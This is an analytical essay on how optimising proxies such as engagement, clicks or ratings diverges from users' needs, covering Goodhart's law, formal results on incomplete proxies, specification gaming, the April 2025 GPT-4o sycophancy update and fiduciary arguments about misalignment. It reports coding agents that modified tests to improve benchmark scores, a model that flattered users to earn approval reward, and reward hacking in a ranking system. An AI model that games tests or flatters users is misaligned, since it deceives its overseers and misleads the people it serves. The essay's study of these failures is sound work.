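### What it costs a user to steer an algorithm

Users who know that an algorithm learns from their behaviour can try to teach it by refusing what they don't want to see more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how much foresight this takes.

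In one of his examples, a person wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting. The reflective self decides whether to start listening, and the impulsive self determines how long the listening lasts. These songs keep people listening longer, so an algorithm that maximises engagement will favour them unless enough people turn them down. Distracting music is still better than none, so a user who refuses it gives up something now in the hope of better recommendations later.

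If enough users want calm music, steering is easy. The hard case is a user whose wishes are unusual, because the algorithm's first guess follows the crowd. Such a user will refuse the singer only if

1/(1 − γ) > b/(b − a)

where b is the reward from calm music, a is the smaller reward from the singer, and γ is the weight the user gives to the next step compared with the present one. The left-hand side is roughly how many steps ahead the user looks. If b = 5 and a = 4, the user has to look more than 5 steps ahead, and if a = 4.5, more than 10. Users who are less far-sighted accept the tempting item every time. In Shirali's terms, the algorithm then aligns them to its objective instead of the other way round.

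A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, as long as pressing it takes a little effort and the algorithm can observe the press. Suppose b = 5, a = 4, the singer holds the user's attention for twice as long as calm music, and pressing the button takes 0.5 units of effort. The user then needs to look ahead 3.5 steps instead of 5, because they can send the message without giving up the music entirely.

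Shirali applies the same reasoning to a therapy chatbot whose validating replies prolong conversations and delay progress. To steer it, a distressed person would have to turn down comfort now to get better help later. That is a lot to ask, and it may be even harder in practice than in his analysis, which assumes that users know exactly how rewarding each option is and that the algorithm has a complete model of their strategies.

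### Whether the reflective self knows best

Both models treat the reflective self's preferences as authoritative. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, see no reason to assume that people have a consistent set of true preferences underneath their impulses. They imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. SuperReasoner knows what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but nothing guarantees that he can work out by reasoning how to weigh one against the other. If he can't, then Joe has no hidden preference to discover, and SuperReasoner makes no mistake by choosing whichever is displayed more prominently, as Joe does.

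The person chatting at 3 a.m. could be in the same position. They might know everything about sleep and companionship and still have no settled view. A product team that claimed to know what this user "really" wanted would be making it up.

Fumagalli replies that we can identify informed preferences, which are based on accurate information and considered judgement, without assuming that each person has a perfectly rational agent inside them. He cites a rule from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, under which one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the choice changes with details that don't affect welfare, the rule does not rank the two options, unless the person is demonstrably mistaken about what the options are.

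This rule fits both cases well. A student who takes the answer, wrongly believing that it teaches as much as the explanation, has made a demonstrable mistake. Someone who chats late on some nights and goes to bed on others, for no particular reason, may not have made a mistake, and an outsider should hesitate to say which choice shows what that person needs.

### Who is a product team to overrule a user?

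Even if a team is right about what is good for a user, it might not be entitled to act on that judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with another person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because one believes this will be good for them. John Stuart Mill thought that a person's way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode", not because it is the best in itself. On that view, sending an adult to bed takes something from them even if they need the sleep. Followers of Kant object that paternalism treats the person as a means to their own good. Groll, in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, argues that we can disrespect someone's will about their own good even when we do what they want because they want it. A company might show this kind of disrespect if it treated a user's decision as just one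 more piece of evidence about their welfare.

A product team is also in a worse position than a doctor or a friend to judge what a user needs. It has never met the user, and it may not know, for example, that someone online at 3 a.m. works nights. It applies the same policy to millions of people, and its employer may profit more from some conclusions than from others. A company that claims to know people's real needs better than they do can also dismiss any satisfied user as mistaken.

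The objection is strongest against what philosophers call strong paternalism, which overrides a person's goals, as when a team cuts off a chat because it thinks human friends are better. Weak paternalism interferes only with means that would defeat the person's own goals. Offering an explanation to a student who has said they want to pass the exam is at most weak paternalism.

But the objection doesn't justify maximising engagement. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who argue for "nudging" people towards their own goals, point out that any way of presenting options makes some choices more likely than others. A team that tests chatbot replies with and without a closing question, and keeps whichever prolongs the conversation, is also influencing the user, but not for the user's good. Paternalism also requires interference, and a team can find out whether its product leaves people lonelier,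 and tell them, without stopping anyone from using it.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, tries to avoid both errors. It asks Claude to consider a user's immediate desires, final goals, autonomy and wellbeing, but not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. This guidance is clear when a student has mentioned a goal, but otherwise Claude has to guess or ask.

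### Asking, letting users decide, and measuring

Asking users what they want is the obvious alternative to guessing. Researchers did this in an audit of Twitter, covered later with the recommender systems. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they wanted to spend on a platform and comparing this with how long they did. In their model the difference is p/(1 − p), which reveals how moreish the content is. But surveys produce far less data than behaviour does, and users may answer differently at 3 a.m. than at breakfast. Users also can't answer some questions by introspection, such as how lonely they would have been without the chatbot.

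Letting users set the goal respects their autonomy more directly. A student could tell a tutoring product in September to explain and never just give the answer, then demand the answer at midnight in November. If the product refuses, it overrules what the student wants now, and if it gives the answer at once, the setting was pointless. A setting that takes a little effort to switch off is a reasonable compromise. But many people never change a setting, so in practice the company's default would often be the goal. Employers found that far more staff saved for retirement when enrolment was automatic, even though anyone could opt out.

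The remaining option is to measure the outcome people came for. A team can test students later without the chatbot, or compare the loneliness of people who have the product with that of similar people who don't. This can reveal a mistake that users could not have noticed themselves, but it fails when the team measures the wrong outcome. A user who came for an amusing evening has no complaint if their loneliness score stays the same, so someone must first find out what users came for. Value-sensitive design, a method discussed later, includes this step from the start. An average can also hide harm to some users, and no measurement settles whether to stop an adult who has seen the results and wants to keep using the product.

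Each method can make up for some of what the others lack. If students say they want to pass an exam, and those who used the product do worse on it than similar students who didn't, the team can say that the product failed them without guessing at what they wanted. The team has no such basis for saying that the product failed the person who is glad to have chatted until 3 a.m., unless that person also wanted something the chats didn't provide.

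## When raising a proxy stops serving the need

Suppose the person who chats until 3 a.m. also wants time with friends, and both kinds of company do them good. More chatting might then help at first and do harm later, even if the chatbot never changes.

### An invented example: 20 free hours a week

A person has 20 free hours a week. They spend c hours with a chatbot and the other 20 − c with people, and their wellbeing follows an invented formula:

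wellbeing = √c + 2√(20 − c)

The square roots give diminishing returns, so the tenth hour with people or with the chatbot adds less than the first. The 2 makes time with people worth twice as much as the same amount of time with the chatbot. The chatbot's operator records only c and tries to raise it.

| Hours with the chatbot (c) | Hours with people | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8.94 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 |
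| 12.8 | 7.2 | 8.94 |
| 20 | 0 | 4.47 |

The first few hours of chatting replace time with people that was adding little, so wellbeing rises until c = 4. After that, each extra hour lowers it. Wellbeing is back to its starting level by 12.8 hours and is half that level at 20 hours, although the proxy has risen throughout. A team that looked only at users between 0 and 4 hours would correctly find that the heavier users in that group were better off.

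Someone with full information and self-control would stop at four hours, so longer use must have some other cause, such as the impulsive self in the two-selves user model. The studies of companion chatbots described later address whether real chatbot use follows a curve of this shape.

### Why the parts a proxy leaves out shrink

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. Their model has four parts:

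- The world has L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and the person wants more of each. Their utility, U(s), rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited, which the model expresses as C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so at the limit one attribute can rise only if another falls.
- Each attribute i has a floor, bᵢ, below which it cannot go.
- The proxy rises with J of the attributes and ignores the rest, where J < L.

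In the 20-hour example, the attributes are c and h, where h is the hours with people. The limit is c + h − 20 ≤ 0, both floors are zero, and the proxy is c.

Theorem 1 concerns a system that raises the proxy as far as it will go and settles at a final state, s*. Every omitted attribute k is then at its floor:

s*ₖ = bₖ

If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. The system therefore finishes only when every omitted attribute is at its floor, which in the example means h = 0.

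Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the damage has no limit. Take all the states that the resources allow and that are worth at least u to the person:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

This set must be compact for every u, which roughly means that a large enough move in any direction makes the state infeasible or gives utility below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if fully optimising any incomplete proxy eventually lowers utility to any level u, however low, provided that an omitted attribute's minimum value is low enough.

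The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per extra unit of the limited resource spent on it, or (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ). In the example, the sensitivities are 1/(2√c) for the chatbot and 1/√(20 − c) for people. Both equal 0.25 at c = 4. At c = 12.8, a little more time with the chatbot adds about 0.14 utility per hour but replaces time with people worth about 0.37 per hour.

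Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Whichever two of these the proxy included, utility rose at first and later fell below its starting level.

### Who ends up worse off

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 philosophy paper, raises two objections to Theorem 2. First, the floors may be too high for the damage to appear. Second, the compactness condition rules out any utility that has a lower limit, yet a proxy can surely do harm even when utility has one. In the 20-hour example, nobody can spend fewer than zero hours with people, and wellbeing can't fall below zero, so Theorem 2 doesn't explain the loss.

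Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute starts above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, this condition guarantees that full optimisation leaves the person worse off. The example meets the condition because the person starts at 8.94 and can reach at most 4.47 without other people.

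But suppose someone sees people for one hour a week and spends the other 19 hours alone, which adds nothing to their wellbeing. By the same formula, their wellbeing is 2√1 = 2. If the chatbot took all 20 hours, it would rise to 4.47, so even the most aggressive optimisation would help this person. The same holds for anyone in the example who starts with fewer than five hours of human company. Keeping the one hour with people and chatting for the other 19 would be better still, at 6.36. One product with one objective could therefore help its most isolated users and harm the rest, and an average over all users might show neither effect.

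### Where real products depart from the model

The model assumes that the system maximizes one fixed proxy. But companies change their metrics and set limits, as XiaoIce's team did when it capped sessions at 30 minutes, and users can leave. As Neth points out, the results describe only the long run and don't specify how quickly a system gets there, so a product might never get near the harmful end of the curve.

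The model also assumes that attributes compete for resources. This fits any measure based on users' time, because a week has a fixed number of hours. It fits a translation tool much less well, because users don't give up anything else in their lives to get a more accurate translation. Attributes can also support each other. For example, if a chatbot helped a shy person practise conversation, more chatting might lead to more time with people.

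The theorems also don't apply if the proxy includes every attribute, but the weights then have to be about right. Suppose the company scores a week at 1.1 points per hour with the chatbot and 1 point per hour with people. The score is highest at c = 20, the worst split for the user. Other mistakes can still leave the user better off than with no chatbot. The score √c + √(20 − c) wrongly treats both kinds of company as equally valuable, but it peaks at c = 10, where wellbeing is 9.49, higher than at c = 0.

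Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general result about such proxies. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. When the possible states are bounded, some proxy that counts every attribute will drive utility to a level η or lower if and only if at least one efficient state has utility that low. In the 20-hour example, every full week is efficient, including the one with no human company. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that harmful proxies exist and can't say how often training would produce one.

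### What restraint and revision require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest preventing the system from changing the omitted attributes. The isolated person's chatbot could then fill the 19 empty hours but not the hour with people. For the person with a full week, the rule would forbid any chatting, losing the benefit of the first four hours. The rule is also hard to apply because designers would have to protect a large set of attributes, some of which they may not know about.

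They also suggest revising the proxy at regular intervals so that it always contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity. In the example, the company would raise c to 4, where the two sensitivities are equal, and then stop. Theorem 3 guarantees an improvement only close to the current state, so the system must change things slowly enough for people to react. The system must also be efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. Without that assumption, the worst case is so bad that the safest choice is to switch the system off immediately.

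The two remedies combined lead to the best possible state. At each step, the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system holds everything else constant. Neth objects that this requires a team to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and a team that could do this would hardly need a proxy.

Neth's alternative is less demanding because the team has to know only whether the true outcome is getting better or worse. The team raises the best proxy it has, stops if the outcome gets worse, and then looks for a better proxy. A team building a companion chatbot could estimate the direction of change with regular A/B tests that measure loneliness. This method may not reach the best state, and the outcome might get worse from the first step.

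### Four ways a measure fails under optimisation

A proxy can also fail for reasons other than competition for resources. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimisation breaks the statistical link between a proxy and a goal.

Regressional failure comes from noise. A company tests 50 greetings for its chatbot and keeps the one with the highest average rating. The winner is probably better than most, but probably also lucky. If the real differences and the noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, the winner's real lead is on average half its measured lead. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but picking the top scorer is still a good choice on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this form of failure seems the easiest to beat, because a statistician can discount the measured lead.

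In the extremal case, optimisation takes the product outside the range where anyone has observed the relationship between the proxy and the need. For example, a team might study people who use the product for 0 to 4 hours a week, fit a rising straight line, and then aim for 15 hours. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two versions of this case. The team's formula may be too simple, as with the straight line, or the relationship may change beyond some point, for instance when chatting starts to replace sleep. The extremal case is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the data from ordinary use can look excellent.

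Causal failure occurs when a team changes the proxy without affecting what made it a good sign of the user's need. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so length correlates with quality. Training a chatbot to give longer answers then makes its answers longer but no better.

The adversarial form requires a second party with its own aims. If a shopping assistant recommends the products with the best reviews, sellers have a reason to buy five-star reviews. Once they do, the reviews no longer reflect quality. The second party can also be the AI system itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models in its experiments as too weak to manipulate their proxy, but says later models might. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*,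 cite recent reports of coding agents that modified tests to improve their benchmark results.

Noise alone makes the gain smaller than it looks, but the extremal and adversarial mechanisms can turn the gain into a loss.

### When the link survives

A proxy can also remain useful under heavy optimisation. Some researchers model the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error, and study what happens to G as M gets very high. The result depends largely on the tails of the distributions of G and ξ, meaning how often extreme values occur. People's heights have light tails, so nobody is ten times as tall as average, but incomes have heavy tails. According to the summary in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier by comparison.

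Earlier work mostly assumed that a proxy's error is unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They first consider a goal and an error that are both normally distributed, with the goal varying more. As the cutoff on the proxy rises, the correlation between proxy and goal among cases above it falls to zero, but the expected goal keeps rising, a result they call benign. If the error is unrelated to the goal and the goal's variance is four times the error's, raising a very high cutoff by 10 raises the expected goal by about 8. A falling correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that optimisation has stopped helping.

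In the second case, the goal has a light tail, the error has a heavy one, and the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is smallest. Very high scores then come almost entirely from error, and the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum. In one version, doubling the cutoff reduces that expected value to about a quarter of what it was.

Chat logs might resemble this second case. XiaoIce's longest reported conversation had about 300 times as many turns as its average one. If conversations that long come mainly from sleeplessness or compulsion, a team that selects for them is selecting for those problems. A single conversation can't establish the shape of the tail, though, and Majka and El-Mhamdi note that in practice nobody has access to the goal or the error. They call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications.

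### How limited optimisation can help

A team that doesn't know the tails can still limit how far it pushes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from ordinary behaviour, such as the way people normally drive, and require only that the proxy and the true outcome have a positive correlation, r, under that behaviour. They then prove a lower limit on the true gain:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)]

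Both gains are in standard deviations, and D (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the system's situations and actions depart from ordinary ones. Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If D = 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If D = 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the true outcome may have got worse. The theorem doesn't apply to a system that does things ordinary behaviour never includes.

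Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in simulations. In the diabetes simulation, the system doses insulin, the true outcome is the patient's health, and the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. The table shows scores for the true outcome. Higher scores are better, and each row has its own scale.

| Task | Ordinary behaviour | Proxy without restraint | Proxy with restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
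| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

Unrestrained optimisation was worse than ordinary behaviour in every task, and restrained optimisation was better. In the glucose task, the restraint had to apply to glucose levels. Keeping each dose close to normal did not help, because slightly low doses add up to dangerous glucose levels. A chatbot could fail in the same way if each reply looked normal but the user's week gradually changed.

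The restrained scores are somewhat better than a product team could expect, since they come from the strength of restraint that worked best on the true outcome, which a team usually can't see. For the language model, the "true" outcome was itself a proxy, the score from a larger model of human preferences.

Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about far more capable systems. They argue that if such a system fully maximises a fixed proxy for outcomes, it will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Their main proof assumes that designers who know the value of one outcome can infer nothing about the value of others, except perhaps very similar ones. That assumption seems too pessimistic about human needs.

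But they also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. The system now maximises λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from its starting behaviour), where λ is the strength of optimisation. If a proxy is allowed to contain any information about the true objective, however little, some proxy and some λ give a better result than the starting behaviour. The one condition is that starting behaviours that look equally good in advance sometimes turn out to differ in value. The theorem does not tell a team how to find the right proxy or the right λ. In the 20-hour example, the right stopping point is four hours, but the company cannot identify it from its record of c.

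Cross and colleagues favour a different restraint, the quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the 10% of actions that the proxy scores highest, instead of always taking the top one. This makes it less likely to choose the rare action that scores highly only because the proxy is wrong.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, replace the single proxy with many requirements, each with its own threshold for "good enough". Once the system meets a threshold, further improvement on that requirement earns nothing and so can't make up for failing another. In the 20-hour example, a company might require at least 3 hours with the chatbot and at least 15 with people, which would keep c between 3 and 5.

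Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also test the system on requirements that played no part in its training, to see whether it has learned more than the list it was given. By their simplest method, a team needs about 3,500 new requirements to estimate how much worse its system does on them than on the old ones, to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and with 95% confidence. They leave open how to choose requirements that reflect what people want.

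## How this differs from specification gaming, and whether it is misalignment

A coding agent that modifies the tests it is supposed to pass and a companion chatbot that keeps people writing both raise a score without providing the benefit the score was supposed to indicate. The two problems have different causes and remedies. The agent's developers would call its behavior cheating, but the chatbot is doing what its developers wanted, and it is much less obvious that the chatbot is misaligned.

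### The boat that went in circles

In specification gaming, a system meets its objective as written but not as its designers intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard example from Coast Runners, a boat-racing computer game. An AI agent learned the game by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and gradually favouring those that earned more reward. Its designers wanted it to finish the race as quickly as possible. To make learning easier, they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. The agent learned to steer the boat in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

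Circling was the best strategy for the task as scored. If a direct race earns 100 points in total and circling earns 5 points a second, a boat that circles for more than 20 seconds outscores one that finishes. A known remedy is to reward the boat for progress along the course and subtract that reward if it goes back, so that a full circle earns nothing. These rewards are called potential-based, and Krakovna and colleagues warn that other rewards for intermediate steps can change which strategy is best.

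Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 cases of specification gaming by 2020. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues blame such results on the way people specified the task, not on the learning algorithm, which found an ingenious way to earn the reward. A substitution failure also starts with a badly chosen objective, so that can't be what distinguishes it from specification gaming.

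### Who changed the task, and who was surprised

| | Specification gaming | Substitution failure |
|---|---|---|
| Who changed the task? | The system, by finding an unintended way to score | The builders, by choosing an objective that doesn't bring what users need |
| Did the system do what its builders asked? | Only literally | Yes, as they meant it |
| Were the builders surprised? | Yes, by the system's behaviour | Not by its behaviour, though perhaps by its effect on users, if they ever measure it |

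The first row is less clear-cut than it looks, because rewarding the boat for hitting blocks also changed the task. But its designers still wanted it to finish the race, and anyone who watched for a minute could see that it wasn't racing. A minute of watching Chai's chatbot would have shown a person and a program exchanging messages, as Chai's researchers hoped. The researchers would have had to follow that person after the chat ended to find out whether they were any less lonely.

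The same metric can fail through specification gaming or through problem reformulation. It would have been specification gaming if XiaoIce had prolonged its chats by pretending not to understand, which its developers guarded against. Their precautions would not have caught a reformulation failure, such as a chatbot that held a lonely person's interest for six months and left them just as lonely.

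The remedies differ too. The boat's designers can correct the reward until it matches what they intended, but that doesn't help a chatbot team that intends to produce longer conversations, because its reward already matches. Krakovna and colleagues point out that better learning algorithms are more likely to find loopholes, so a precise specification matters more as algorithms improve. In a substitution failure, a better algorithm raises the wrong quantity faster without needing a loophole.

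*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) draws the line differently. It describes a ranking system that learned from clicks, although its stated goal was "relevant, useful content". Clicks rose while retention and trust declined, and the content became more sensational and repetitive. The problem took several weeks to detect. Pandey classes this as reward hacking, another name for specification gaming. The result did surprise the builders, but the system got its clicks by showing people things they clicked on, which is what the builders had trained it to do. It was therefore a substitution failure until somebody checked. Pandey gives no figures for the decline, so the case is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

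### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

An episode from April 2025 is harder to classify. On 24 April OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it aimed to please users even when it shouldn't have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists flattery, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions as examples. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

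During training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

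Changing how much quality and approval count towards the reward can make training favour flattery, even if neither signal becomes less accurate. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 80% of the reward and approval for 20%, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 7.4 to 6.6. If the split is 60 to 40, the flattering answer does, 7.2 to 6.8.

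OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before the launch. Its automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI chose to launch on the favourable numbers despite the testers' doubts.

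The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the flattery problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the A/B test. The automated tests didn't depend on users' approval, but they didn't measure flattery either, so the only warning was the testers' vague unease.

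In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the longer account, it called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also acknowledged that many more people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

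The training failure was specification gaming. The model earned reward through sycophancy, which OpenAI's rules discourage, and the company withdrew it within days of noticing. The launch decision was closer to a substitution failure. OpenAI wanted to know whether the update was good for its users, and it accepted evidence that they liked it as the answer. The company corrected the mistake quickly because it kept checking the model after release and had a written standard to compare it with. A company without such a standard could have shipped the same model, seen the same ratings and counted it as a success.

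### An argument that substitution failure is misalignment

Alignment usually means making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Specification gaming is misalignment on almost any version of that definition, because the system departs from what its own designers intended. To show that substitution failure is misalignment too takes a longer argument:

1. A company offers a product as a way to meet a need.
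2. Its developers optimise the product for something else.
3. Under optimisation, the two come apart.
4. Alignment concerns the user as well as the developer.
5. So the product is misaligned.

Each of the four premises is open to a serious objection.

### Users agreed to the product

The objection to the first premise is that users got what they signed up for. An adult who downloads an app like Chai's for amusement, accepts the terms and is amused has no grounds for complaint. This is correct, and it excludes many products from the argument.

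But the terms of service don't settle what a company has offered. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, approaches the question through the law and ethics of fiduciaries, people such as trustees who must put someone else's interests before their own. A fiduciary has power over another person's welfare and has undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in that person's interest, and that person reasonably relies on the undertaking. Power alone isn't enough, since employers have it over their staff without thereby becoming fiduciaries.

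Lange argues that developers can give this undertaking through design. An assistant built for advice or companionship expresses attentiveness and concern, and so invites people to rely on it. The undertaking is stronger when the product is meant for sensitive matters, draws out personal information, and is designed for months of use. A general-purpose assistant would also qualify if someone has used it for months and given it many personal details. He says fiduciary law typically holds people to such undertakings even if a contract disclaims them.

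Some legal scholars disagree about the nature of these duties. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel regard them as default contract terms, the terms both sides would have chosen if they had bargained. On that view, a company might be able to free itself from the duties by telling users plainly that it trains its chatbot to keep them talking. Lange doesn't try to settle the dispute, but he doubts that warnings do much good against flattery, because people forget them or assume that the current conversation is an exception.

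### This is ordinary business ethics

Critics of the second premise can reasonably ask what the vocabulary of alignment adds, since every company pursues something other than its customers' needs. A bakery is run to make money, and nobody calls its bread misaligned for that reason. If the bread is bad, people can already describe the problem in terms of business ethics and consumer law.

A financial adviser who earns commission has a conflict of interest, but the commission is separate from the advice, and the firm can change how it pays her. Lange argues that the incentive and the behaviour are much harder to separate in a commercial assistant, where the engagement metric is also what the developers optimise. Chai's system, for example, selected each reply using a score that predicted engagement. This built the company's interest into the product's behaviour, and changing the behaviour would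 have meant changing the objective. Substitution failure can be a matter of both business ethics and alignment, and Lange's argument draws heavily on business ethics.

He also separates metrics that create a conflict of interest from those that don't. A loyal developer should optimise signals that track the user's benefit. A satisfaction rating is an imperfect proxy, and relying on it is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows the rating is misleading but doesn't correct it because that would reduce engagement. A metric tied to retention or revenue creates a conflict from the start. By this standard, OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings was a lapse of competence, which it corrected, while Chai's use of retention is a conflict of interest, whatever its researchers intended.

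### The two may not come apart

The third premise doesn't hold for every product. Concert bookings are one exception, and in the 20-hour example even heavy use helped people who started with very little company. The mathematics shows when a proxy and a need diverge but not how often they do, so the premise needs evidence for each kind of product.

Lange's argument doesn't depend on this premise. A trustee who puts the trust's money into a venture from which she personally profits has broken her duty even if the venture succeeds, because nobody can rely on a judgement made under a conflict of interest. A developer who tunes an assistant for retention is in the same position even if no user is worse off. Not having to show harm makes the duty easier to enforce, but it also means that Lange is describing a different wrong from substitution failure. If a chatbot tuned for retention happened to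 relieve loneliness, the tuning would be disloyal in his sense but not a substitution failure. A charity with nothing to gain could commit a substitution failure without being disloyal, by choosing a bad proxy and never checking it.

Lange's duty of care comes closer. It obliges a developer to find out what a competent person in that position would know. A user reading their conversations one at a time can hardly notice that they have been withdrawing from friends for months, but the developer may be able to see the pattern across many users. A developer who could look for such patterns and doesn't has breached the duty, whatever they would have found. This is almost the same as the third condition for a substitution failure, that nobody checks. But to fulfil the duty, a developer has to watch its users more closely, and Lange accepts that this gives it more power over them.

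### The system is aligned with its developer

The strongest objection is to the fourth premise. If alignment means that a system does what its developer intends, a chatbot that maximises conversation is aligned when its developer wants it to do that. On this definition, users may have a grievance against the developer, but there is nothing wrong with the AI.

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling reject this definition in their chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). They divide alignment into a technical part, which is how to make a system follow a given set of values or instructions, and a normative part, which is what those values should be. In their account, alignment involves four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. A system is misaligned if it disproportionately favours

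- the AI system at the expense of the user or of society,
- the user at the expense of society,
- the developer at the expense of the user or of society, or
- society at the expense of the user.

A product is also misaligned if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone else. Harm to the developer is not one of the criteria for misalignment. If strong privacy protections help users but ruin the business, Gabriel and Keeling say the product may be aligned but not commercially viable.

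Most substitution failures in commercial products would count as favouring the developer at the user's expense, and Gabriel and Keeling mention technologies that optimise for engagement at the expense of wellbeing as existing examples. The charity with the bad proxy would fall under harm that benefits nobody, provided that its users were harmed and not merely left unhelped. A product that wastes a lonely person's evenings probably harms them, but one that has no effect fits this category less well.

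In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling give a reason for including people other than the developer. They argue that proposals to align AI with human intentions, or to make it helpful, honest and harmless, don't take seriously the need to justify a system's operation to the people it affects. A company can't justify a chatbot to a lonely user by saying that it does what the company wanted.

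One remaining difficulty is deciding what counts as "disproportionately", because every commercial product serves its developer to some extent. Gabriel and Keeling would settle what is proportionate by principles that emerge from a fair process of public deliberation, but no such process has yet fixed how many extra minutes of chat a company may fairly seek. Another difficulty is that their standard for the user is modest. An assistant is aligned with a user when it benefits them, when they ask, in the way they expect. A student who asks for help to pass an exam and gets only answers can complain under this standard, but someone who asks for company at 3 a.m. and enjoys it may not be able to.

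A sceptic could still object that Gabriel and Keeling use "misalignment" so broadly that it covers most of what companies do wrong. The objection has some force, because misalignment with developers and misalignment with users need different work. Research on making models follow their developers' intentions would have stopped the boat from circling, but it would make an engagement-seeking chatbot better at seeking engagement. It is therefore clearer to say with whom a product is misaligned. A substitution failure can occur even when the system is perfectly aligned with its developer. When a product invites people to rely on it for a need and its developers train it on something that doesn't serve that need, it is misaligned with its users. This doesn't apply to an app that people use as a pastime and that promises nothing more.

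### Whether fiduciary duties would help

If developers do owe users loyalty, Lange thinks they must first try to eliminate a conflict of interest. If they can't, they must neutralise it so that it doesn't affect their judgement. If that fails, they must stop the activity. To neutralise the conflict, he proposes separating the staff who are responsible for engagement from those who design training and evaluation, having outsiders review the objectives, and recording the reasons for decisions that affect users. He concedes that these measures depend on technical progress in separating engagement from what the system optimises.

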